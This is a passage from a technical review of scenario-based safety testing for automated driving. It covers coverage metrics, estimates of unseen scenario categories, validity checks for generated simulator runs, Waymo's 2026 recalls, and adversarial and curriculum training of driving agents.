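A tester could reach 100% coverage even more easily with a single category, "driving on a motorway", which would apply at every instant without distinguishing one situation from another. False detections also raise the score. De Gelder and colleagues therefore also measured which nearby vehicles had a main part in a scenario. Every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the same lane had one, but vehicles two lanes away never did because no category involved them.

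The two kinds of coverage also conflict. Adding an eleventh category with no examples yet would make the list more complete but reduce tag coverage from 100% to 91%. A tester who has to report a high percentage therefore has a reason to keep the list short.

### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can count categories that nobody has seen, but a tester can calculate how common such a category could be. If a category has frequency p, the chance that it is absent from N independent scenarios is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

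N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If a category makes up 0.1% of scenarios, about 2,995 independent scenarios are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same reasoning, applied to deaths rather than missing categories. If the recordings come in groups of ten near-copies, for example from cars in the same traffic jam, 2,995 scenarios count as only about 300 independent ones, and the chance of seeing the category falls to 26%.

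Seeing all of several rare categories takes more data than seeing one. With ten categories that each have a frequency of 0.001, 2,995 scenarios have only about a 60% chance of including them all, and reaching 95% takes about 5,300. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until they have every coupon in a set. Hauer and colleagues applied it to driving scenarios in 2019. They added one imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones, scaled down the other frequencies so the total stayed at 1, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. In their artificial data, about 3,000 draws were enough for a new category with a frequency of 0.001, whether there were 15 known categories or 45.

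In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation with categories that a neural network had found in highD. The network compresses three seconds of motion for up to nine vehicles into a list of numbers. It then assigns the scenario to the nearest entry in a catalogue, which it learns at the same time. They trained catalogues of 64, 128 and 256 entries, and the network used all but three entries of the largest.

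The table gives the number of scenarios needed to see every category with 95% confidence. The first row comes from the formula above, and the others come from the study's simulations.

| Known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (formula) | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

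Three of the simulated figures are slightly below the formula's. Exact values could not be, since collecting every category takes at least as many draws as collecting one of them. Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than their accuracy target required.

Roßberg and colleagues conclude, contrary to Hauer and colleagues, that the number of categories matters. The frequency of the rarest category probably matters more. The training set had 9,841 scenarios, so a category with a single member has a frequency of about 1 in 10,000, and seeing it again with 95% confidence takes about 29,500 draws. One such category would explain the jump in required scenarios from 3,853 to 29,986. By this criterion, the same recordings are sufficient with 64 categories and insufficient with 128, so the result depends on how finely the network divides the traffic.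 Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Too few group dissimilar scenarios together, while too many make the data look inadequate.

The frequencies also differ from those on real roads, where drivers mostly keep their lane, because the researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. Even the strictest threshold in the table is lenient for safety purposes. If a scenario lasts three seconds, a frequency of 1 in 100,000 means about once in 83 hours of driving, and many dangerous situations are much rarer.

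A tester can get a stronger result by fixing the list of categories first and then collecting 2,995 new, independent scenarios. If every one fits the list, all the missing categories together make up less than 0.1% of traffic, with 95% confidence, however many there are. The tester needs a way to recognise a scenario that fits no category. Roßberg and colleagues' network always picks the nearest catalogue entry, so it would put an overturned lorry into an existing category unless the tester also set a maximum distance.

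### Comparing tests with recorded traffic

Another approach is to look for traffic patterns that occur in recordings but seldom in the tests. Mühlenstädt and Bause turned each moment of traffic into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record whether one is following, leading, beside or facing another. The researchers drew small graphs for 18 common patterns, such as a cut-in, and used a program to search for them in the larger graphs. Unlike a fixed list of parameters, a graph can describe any number of vehicles.

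One study compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities, taken from the Argoverse 2 data, with 2,050 scenes generated for the study in CARLA. The study's 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the road users in the two sets, and the other 38% fit none of the patterns.

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
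| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following at a junction with oncoming traffic | 9.1% | 2.6% |

The simulated traffic had too few complicated junctions. Speeds could also differ within patterns that both sets contained. In one common pattern, CARLA had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 m/s. These gaps come from the script that generated the traffic, so a tester could fill many of them with a better script in the same simulator.

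Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together, so that a tester can look for recorded scenes with no simulated scene nearby. This removes the need to draw patterns by hand. They checked it mainly by inspecting plots and nearest matches, so there is no evidence yet that it finds gaps that matter for safety. Neither method can detect a situation that is missing from both the simulations and the recordings.

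Crash research offers a reference list that doesn't depend on one set of recordings. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy of 95 kinds of conflict, such as turning across another vehicle's path, from a large American study of everyday driving. People label a small number of camera clips, and a vision-language model learns from them to label many more. A smaller network then learns to predict those labels from features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed, which makes it practical to label a whole fleet's driving.

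This approach has drawbacks for safety testing. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, its features may contain no trace of the person, and the conflict may go unlabelled. The taxonomy also describes conflicts involving human drivers, so it may leave out mistakes that people rarely make.

### Generated runs that don't count

With a generative simulator, the tester also has to check whether the requested scenario took place. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only cars. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore separate three quantities:

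- Requested coverage is the set of conditions that the tester asked for.
- Realised coverage is the part of that set that occurred in the simulated runs.
- Valid coverage is the part supported by plausible runs that are neither duplicates nor the result of a simulator error.

For example, a tester might request 20 combinations of weather and manoeuvre. If 16 occur and 12 of those have at least one valid run, realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%. A valid run counts even if it is safe. Because the traffic responds to the agent, the tester has to repeat the process for each new agent.

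Counting every dangerous-looking event in a simulator can greatly overstate the number of valid ones. Of 1,219 such events from a generative traffic simulator, Cui and colleagues classed 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid near misses or similar events, and 690, more than half, as artefacts.

They then compared ways of selecting 100 of these events. Selecting for coverage alone gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts or otherwise invalid events. WM-Cov's selection gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts or otherwise invalid events, with almost the same coverage (0.23 compared with 0.24). The absence of artefacts was largely built in, because the selection score subtracts points for artefact risk and events labelled as artefacts get a high risk value. The result therefore depends mostly on the labels, so a tester needs to know how reliable they are.

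An audit of 141 events identified artefacts perfectly, but the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most of the disagreement was over which failures were duplicates. This affects the number of distinct failure modes, which is one of the things a tester most wants to know.

The main test used DriveArena, a platform that generates camera images while a driving agent is in control. Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs with two learned agents, UniAD and VAD, using six prompts, such as fog at dawn with cyclists. The table shows how many runs were fully realised.

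| Agent | Runs of 5 seconds | Runs of 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

Of the 360 requests, 304 were fully realised and the other 56 left only partial records. In one group of 15, UniAD never produced a driving response. In a further test on other routes, 74 of 80 requests were fully realised.

The 84% success rate is the share of runs that the software completed and recorded, whether or not the images contained the fog or the cyclists. Cui and colleagues state that it is not evidence of visual realism or sufficient testing. The shortfall in longer runs still matters, because some dangers take time to develop. If a tester drops the incomplete runs without reporting it, the remaining runs will overrepresent scenarios that are easy to simulate.

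### When to stop testing

WM-Cov's stopping rule looks at a recent window of runs. The tester may stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. Valid coverage has grown by less than a chosen amount.
2. The number of newly found valid failure modes is below a chosen limit.
3. The uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow enough.
4. The share of artefacts is below a limit.
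5. No required condition is still missing.

This is better than a fixed number of runs because the tester has to state what further testing would need to add. In a demonstration on a constructed set of events, WM-Cov reached its stopping point after 66 runs, while selection for coverage alone took 109. The demonstration applied the conditions on coverage, failure modes and artefacts, but not the one on the failure probability. That condition would have been hard to satisfy, because even 66 independent runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is at most 4.4%, at 95% confidence.

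The second condition is easy to meet by accident. If a failure mode occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a window of 50 runs will miss it 95% of the time. A generator that keeps producing the same kind of danger also stops finding new failure modes, as the flow trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did in the cyclist test, so the tester would stop only because its scenarios lack variety.

It is safer to treat the rule as a signal to change method. When the search stops finding new failure modes, the tester can restart with another generator or use quality-diversity search, which rewards scenarios that fall into empty cells. If new failure modes then appear, the first method had stopped too early. If none do, the tester can use a fresh sample from the nominal distribution to bound the total probability of everything still unseen, by the calculation used for missing categories. The tester should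 fix the size of that sample in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the result is favourable makes it look more certain than it is.

### What industry and regulators ask for

Engineers in the industry regard completeness as an open problem. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one large car company. A few of them proposed 12 questions about testing, six of which concerned completeness or coverage. Five people then rated the questions for importance and urgency. The question of how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete tied for first, with 4.4 out of 5.

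Song and colleagues searched for studies on how to judge coverage of the scenario space, found 159 distinct papers and judged only one to be relevant. That paper's method selects recorded scenarios by the driving skill they require, then learns how their parameters vary together to generate plausible variations. The practitioners liked it, but it was still unclear what the coverage target should be, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it, and how it relates to completeness and safety. Only one paper qualified partly because the search excluded work that didn't explicitly address end-to-end systems, and most methods for measuring scenario coverage make no assumption about how the agent works inside.

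A United Nations framework for approving automated vehicles requires test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately, according to de Gelder and colleagues. They say testers can use ISO 34503 to describe an ODD and ISO 34504 to tag scenarios when compiling the tests. Mühlenstädt and Bause add that ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without any component breaking, and UL 4600, on safety arguments for autonomous products, both address coverage criteria and how to measure them. Neither paper gives a percentage that a manufacturer must reach, and de Gelder and colleagues leave suitable thresholds to future research.

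A coverage target needs to specify what a vehicle must do as well as the ODD, which describes where it may drive. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, propose combining ODD conditions with a list of 21 behaviours, such as changing lane or responding to a cut-in. A test target might then be a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. They present the list as an illustration and don't claim it is complete. It has no separate entry for stopping at a flooded road or obeying a police officer's hand signals, both of which Waymo's cars had trouble with in 2026.

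### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. A creek in San Antonio swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

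Flooding was already a known category, since Waymo had presented a generated flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier as an example of what its world model could simulate. The defect in the recall was specific to higher-speed roads, so a tester could have covered a "flooded road" tag with runs on quiet streets and never found it. Pairwise coverage of flooding and speed limit would have required a run on a flooded road with a higher speed limit.

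The run would also have needed the right pass criterion to reveal the failure, since coverage measures only what the tests exercised. The car recognised the hazard and slowed down, and it could have entered the water without hitting anyone. A simulator that counts only collisions might have recorded a pass, particularly if it didn't model water carrying a car away.

Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April when cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The report attributes the events to the software either failing to recognise the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

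These two failure modes fall under one named category. A test with cones on an otherwise empty freeway might reveal the first. A test for the second must combine a construction zone, a freeway and another hazard, and even full pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee that the test set includes one.

By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had software intended to fix the problem. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By then, California had barred the cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9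 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

Two other recalls involved cars that responded correctly at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The other recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car obeyed the officer, then moved forward after an obstruction blocked its view of the officer. In both cases, a simulation that ended a few seconds after the car stopped would have marked the right cell as covered and recorded a pass.

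The recall reports don't describe Waymo's testing, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests lacked these cases or included them and the agent passed. Either way, an agent can meet a category's target and still fail often in it. If the target is 10 runs and the agent passes them all, its failure rate in that category could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 passes in a row, and those runs must reflect how the category varies on real roads, because ten runs in flooded cul-de-sacs don't show how the agent handles a flooded 40 mph road.

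Waymo first responded to the flooding by narrowing the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Narrowing the ODD can prevent accidents immediately. It also raises measured coverage without any new tests, because testers no longer have to fill the excluded cells. But the car still has to stop when water rises where no forecast or map predicted it. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions that a vehicle actually meets, and call for a way to measure how much of the target operational domain the ODD includes.

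A larger fleet encounters rare combinations sooner. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips occurs about five times a week. A tester sampling at random would need about 300,000 independent trips to be 95% sure of encountering it at least once, and the fleet drives that many in a little over four days.

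## Do generated scenarios make trained agents safer?

Once a search has found situations in which an agent fails, engineers can train the agent on them. In simulation, this usually lowers the agent's collision rate. The size of the improvement depends on how closely the test scenarios resemble the training scenarios, and the largest improvements appear when the same generator produced both.

### Three training schemes

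The simplest scheme mixes a fixed set of generated cases into the training data. An agent that learns by imitation also needs an example of what to do in each case. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs every attack with an escape path for the planner to copy. A fixed set becomes less useful as training goes on, because an agent learns little from repeating cases it already handles.

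A curriculum changes the scenarios as the agent improves. Engineers can set the order by hand, for instance by adding cars at each stage, or a program can choose scenarios based on the agent's results. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a teacher program that builds the simplest scenarios the agent can't yet solve.

In joint training, the agent and the scenario generator learn against each other. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write the usual objective as

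max_θ min_ψ E[J(π_θ, φ′)],

where J is the agent's total reward, θ stands for the agent's parameters, ψ for the generator's, and φ′ is a generated scenario. The best-known version for driving is CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), from 2023, which attacks the agent's current behaviour and keeps training it on the results.

### Regret and impossible scenarios

In pure adversarial training, the generator gets its highest reward even for crashes the agent cannot avoid, such as the cut-in on ice with a 2 m gap. The agent learns nothing from these crashes.

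Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward the generator for regret instead:

regret = (best achievable score in the scenario) − (agent's score in the same scenario).

In the illustrative table, a safe run scores 1 and a crash scores 0. The last column shows learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's pass rate. Some curricula use learnability instead of regret.

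| Cut-in | Agent passes | Best driver passes | Adversarial reward | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m gap, dry road | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 m gap, wet road | 40% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 20 m gap, wet road, low sun | 0% | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 m gap, ice | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An adversarial generator has no reason to prefer the low-sun scenario to the impossible one. Regret separates them, whereas learnability ignores both.

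Nobody knows the best achievable score for a real driving scenario, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED, has both agents attempt each generated scenario several times, then subtracts the first agent's average score from the antagonist's best. The generator and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the first agent trains to reduce it. If the score includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the difference is largest in the easiest scenario that only the antagonist can solve, so difficulty rises gradually.

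The estimate can be too low or too high. If the antagonist also fails in low sun, the estimated regret is zero and the generator moves on to other scenarios, even if a better driver could pass. Luck can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a crash depends on a coin toss, so that every driver passes half the time. The best of four antagonist runs then scores 0.94 on average, which gives an estimated regret of 0.44 even though no driver could do better. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing approximations fail to identify challenging environments.

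Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in two difficult mazes that its agent had not trained on. The agent reached the goal in 40% of trials in one maze and 18% in the other. An agent trained adversarially reached it in 10% and 0% of trials, and an agent trained on random mazes never reached it in either maze.

### Curricula for driving

*Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024) applies regret-based selection in CARLA. Its program, MATS-Gym, generates junction scenarios from a Scenic description. It varies the agent's route, the number and speed of other cars, and whether those cars keep a safe distance and obey traffic lights. An optimiser proposes settings, and the program replays scenarios with high estimated regret more often.

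The regret estimate compares the agent's best score so far in a scenario with the score the agent now expects, so it doesn't require an antagonist. A scenario the agent has never solved may therefore have low estimated regret. Early in training, the optimiser chose mostly straight routes with fewer, more careful cars.

In three training runs per method, agents trained with the curriculum and agents trained with uniform sampling at first performed similarly on 12 held-out scenarios. Later, performance fell more for the agents trained with uniform sampling. The comparison measured reward and route completion, so it doesn't show whether the curriculum prevented crashes.

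In a much larger experiment, a curriculum mainly made training faster. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on up to 80,000 recorded Waymo scenarios, with one learned policy controlling all the vehicles. With 1,000 training scenarios, the curriculum reached 99% success on unseen recordings a billion steps before uniform sampling did, in 77% less time. A run counts as a success if the agent reaches its goal, even if it crashes on the way. On some measures, the curriculum agents drove less like people.

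### DIVA

A curriculum that selects from random scenarios can do little if nearly all of them are alike. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) demonstrates this with a grid in which a goal's position is the sum of 24 random values, each −1, 0 or 1. Most sums are close to zero, so fewer than 1 in 500 draws put the goal in the outer half of the range.

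Their method, DIVA, applies quality-diversity search to the simulator's parameters:

1. The user chooses features that matter, such as how sharply a racing track turns, and supplies sample values from the target environments (100 by default).
2. The search fills a grid of these features with parameter settings, without running the agent.
3. The agent trains on environments from the grid, drawn in roughly the proportions found in the target samples.

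In a car-racing simulator, Costales and Nikolaidis made varied tracks 32 times rarer than in the original generator. Their method, DIVA, still produced varied tracks, and its agent outperformed agents trained with two leading curriculum methods, even though those agents had about three times as many interactions with the simulator. On 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks, the DIVA agent also beat an agent trained directly on the target distribution.

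The result is only indirect evidence about road safety, because the tracks had no other traffic and the researchers had deliberately made the parameters awkward. Like other quality-diversity searches, DIVA promotes variety only in the features its user specifies.

### Six agents in 2020

Most early work used generated scenarios only for testing. Ding and colleagues also trained driving agents on the dangerous cyclists that their normalizing flow generated. They trained an agent with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, once on uniformly drawn cyclists and once on generated ones, and then tested every agent on both kinds.

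Generated tests showed large differences between the agents, but uniform tests barely separated them, as expected if few uniform scenarios are dangerous. Suppose 9% are dangerous, and one agent crashes in half of those while another crashes in a tenth. Their overall crash rates would be 4.5% and 0.9%, a difference of three or four crashes in 100 runs.

| Algorithms | Effect of training on generated cyclists, when tested on generated cyclists |
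|---|---|
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Already robust after uniform training, with no further gain |
| DDPG, DQN, SAC | Slight improvement |
| PPO, A2C | No improvement, with collision rates that rose during training and never fell |

None of the agents did noticeably worse on uniform cyclists after training on dangerous ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that DDPG, DQN and SAC benefited from being off-policy, which means they store past experience and keep learning from it. PPO and A2C learn only from recent runs, so switching from one kind of danger to another may destabilise them. The experiment can't isolate this cause, because DQN and A2C controlled only acceleration while the other four agents also steered. Ding and colleagues warn that their conclusions may hold only in this environment.

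Koprulu and colleagues later used PPO successfully, which is evidence against a general weakness in the algorithm. They ran hundreds of scenarios in parallel and collected over half a million interactions for each update. However, their scenarios were ordinary recordings, so nobody has tested whether large batches would have fixed the problem with the cyclists.

### Closed-loop results from 2026

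Two 2026 studies that share an author compared training schemes in MetaDrive by testing agents on recordings not used in training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Lamarck's Driving School*, used 100 Waymo and 83 nuScenes scenes, and Mei and colleagues used 98 Waymo scenes, both as recorded and with adversarial traffic. The table shows collision rates and how much they varied between training runs.

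| Training | Mei and colleagues: recorded traffic | Mei and colleagues: adversarial traffic | Ye and colleagues: Waymo | Ye and colleagues: nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 | 18.2% ± 1.1 | 22.2% ± 2.6 |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | not tested | not tested | 15.2% ± 1.3 | 22.9% ± 3.7 |
| CAT | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 | 16.2% ± 1.9 | 20.0% ± 2.5 |
| The study's own method | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 | 13.2% ± 3.1 | 21.9% ± 4.9 |

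CAT reduced collisions by two to five points in every column. Mei and colleagues first improved on it by training the generator to prefer attacks that a rule-based expert could survive, which cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 in roughly 15,000. The collision rate fell only to 14.8% in recorded traffic and 33.3% in adversarial traffic, perhaps because just 4% of the original scenarios were unsolvable. The rest of the gain came from predicting which scenarios the current agent would fail and training on those more often.

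Ye and colleagues compared training schedules and kept the ones that produced the best driving agents. These schedules started with dense traffic, moved on to smooth driving, fast interactions and difficult road layouts, and ended with calm traffic, so they did not simply get harder. The resulting schedule helped on Waymo scenes but made almost no difference to collisions on nuScenes, even though they had selected it using other nuScenes scenes.

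Studies that fine-tune an existing planner report larger gains. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned each planner on only 50 generated scenes and tested it on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark of dangerous situations. *ScenePilot* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on scenes from eight routes, then tested it on two other routes, using scenes pooled from the generators being compared.

| Agent and training scenes | Test | Collisions before | Collisions after |
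|---|---|---|---|
| SAC agent, scenes made against it | New routes, pooled generators | 85.4% | 7.2% |
| SparseDrive, scenes made against it | NeuroNCAP | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive, scenes made against it | NeuroNCAP | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| DiffusionDrive, scenes made against SparseDrive | NeuroNCAP | 37.5% | 30.8% |

The agents differ, so the rows don't measure the effect of the test alone. Still, the 92% reduction in the first row comes from the test that most closely resembles the training. The NeuroNCAP results are better evidence that a planner can learn something general from generated scenes.

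A planner can also get better at predicting paths without driving much more safely. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) inserted threatening road users into 53 reconstructed scenes and trained two planners to evade them. After training, one of the planners, UniAD, predicted much better paths in open-loop tests but improved only modestly on an independent closed-loop benchmark.

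All these results come from simulators, so they don't show by how much the crash rate would fall on a road.

### Over-cautious driving

Training an agent for the worst case can favour one that doesn't move, since staying still avoids most crashes. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this problem with two policies and two environments. The first policy scores 0 in both environments, like a parked car. The second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Training for the worst case selects the first policy because its lowest score is higher. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best available score in the same environment. Minimising the largest regret selects the second policy, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

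Too many scenarios that the agent can't complete also teach it to stay put. Suppose a completed trip earns 1 point, a crash loses 10 and staying put earns nothing. In some scenarios, another car hits any vehicle that sets off, and the agent can't recognise these scenarios in advance. If they make up 2% of training, driving earns 0.78 points on average. If they make up 20%, driving loses 1.2 points on average, so the agent does best by never setting off. Driving and staying put score the same when one scenario in 11 is of this kind.

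Regret doesn't fully solve this problem. A driver who knew what was coming would stay put and score 0, so an agent that sets off and crashes has a regret of 10. The generator would therefore keep producing this scenario, even though the agent could avoid the crash only by knowing in advance what would happen.

Testers can detect over-caution by reporting route completion alongside collisions. Mei and colleagues reported both and found that CAT raised route completion in recorded traffic from 73.7% to 75.7%. Their experiment therefore shows no sign that ordinary adversarial training made the agent too cautious, although they give over-caution as a main reason for removing unsolvable scenarios.

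### Forgetting ordinary driving

Training on dangerous scenarios can also make an agent worse at ordinary driving, as happened at first when Rempe and colleagues tuned a planner on crashes generated by STRIVE. But in newer work, Seyam and colleagues largely preserved normal driving, and agents trained by Mei and colleagues crashed less in recorded traffic.

Small losses of safety in ordinary driving could still matter because ordinary trips are so common. Suppose one trip in 10,000 contains a dangerous encounter, and retraining cuts the agent's crash rate in those encounters from 50% to 25%. That prevents 25 crashes per million trips. An increase of 25 crashes per million trips in ordinary driving would cancel the benefit, and a test on 98 recorded scenes has almost no chance of detecting an increase that small.

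The usual precaution is to keep ordinary scenarios in the training mix. Koprulu and colleagues also give extra weight to scenarios the agent hasn't seen for a while. They do this to keep the scenarios' difficulty scores current, but it also brings back situations the agent might have forgotten.

### Overfitting to the generator

An agent may learn the habits of a particular attacker instead of learning to avoid collisions. If the generator's cars always drift sideways for a second before cutting in, the agent can learn to brake when it detects the drift and still fail to brake for a driver who swerves without warning. *RCG* (2025) argues that CAT and a similar method focus too heavily on getting close to the agent or disrupting its path, which often produces unrealistic attackers. RCG's scenarios imitate the structure of real crashes.

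Scenarios can also be too specific to the agent they were made for. DiffusionDrive improved by only 6.7 points, rather than 18.3, when it trained on scenes made against SparseDrive. Wu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned generator mainly finds the failures of one driving policy and doesn't transfer to unseen policies. A developer may therefore need to generate new training scenes for each major version of an agent.

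### Keeping training and test scenarios apart

A scenario used for training can't also provide independent evidence of safety. If an agent fails 100 cut-ins, trains on them and then passes all 100, it may have learned to handle cut-ins or merely those 100 cases. Rerunning them is still useful for checking that later versions of the agent still pass.

A developer who uses test scenarios to choose between agents also needs new ones for the final test. Suppose ten retrained agents all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 scenarios. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 5% by luck. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate sets of 400 recordings for training, 100 for selecting schedules and 183 for the final test.

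When many scenarios come from the same recording, they should be split into training and test sets by recording rather than at random. Ye and colleagues took their test scenes from recordings they had not used for training. They had made 2,168 variants of their 400 training recordings, or about six scenarios per recording including the original. If they had set aside a random fifth of these scenarios for testing, nearly every test scenario would have come from the same recording as a training scenario.

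Each kind of separation guards against a different error.

| Kept out of training | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whole recordings and locations, with all their variants | The agent has memorised particular scenes |
| Whole scenario families, such as wrong-way drivers | The agent has learned only the dangers it practised |
| One or more generators | The agent has learned an attacker's habits |
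| Scenes made against other agents | The agent handles only attacks aimed at its own earlier weaknesses |

To hold out a family of scenarios, such as cut-ins, the tester has to remove it from the agent's training data for every generator. Otherwise, training on a cut-in from a diffusion model could prepare the agent for a supposedly new cut-in from a language model such as ScenGE's. The generators should also work differently, since two diffusion models trained on the same recordings may miss the same kinds of scenarios.

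Crash rates should be reported separately for each scenario generator. Suppose an agent crashes in 4% of scenes from the generator used in training and 40% of other scenes. A test with equal numbers of both would give an average of 22%, which hides the difference. *Adv-BMT* (2025) evaluates retrained agents separately on 100 unmodified Waymo scenes and 100 collision scenes from its own generator. A third set, from a generator not used in training, would show whether the agents had learned to handle dangerous traffic in general.

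The tester should also run a new search against the retrained agent, because the agent's weaknesses change and a fixed test set doesn't adapt to them. If engineers then train on the failures found, the next version needs a fresh test, because those failures are now training data.
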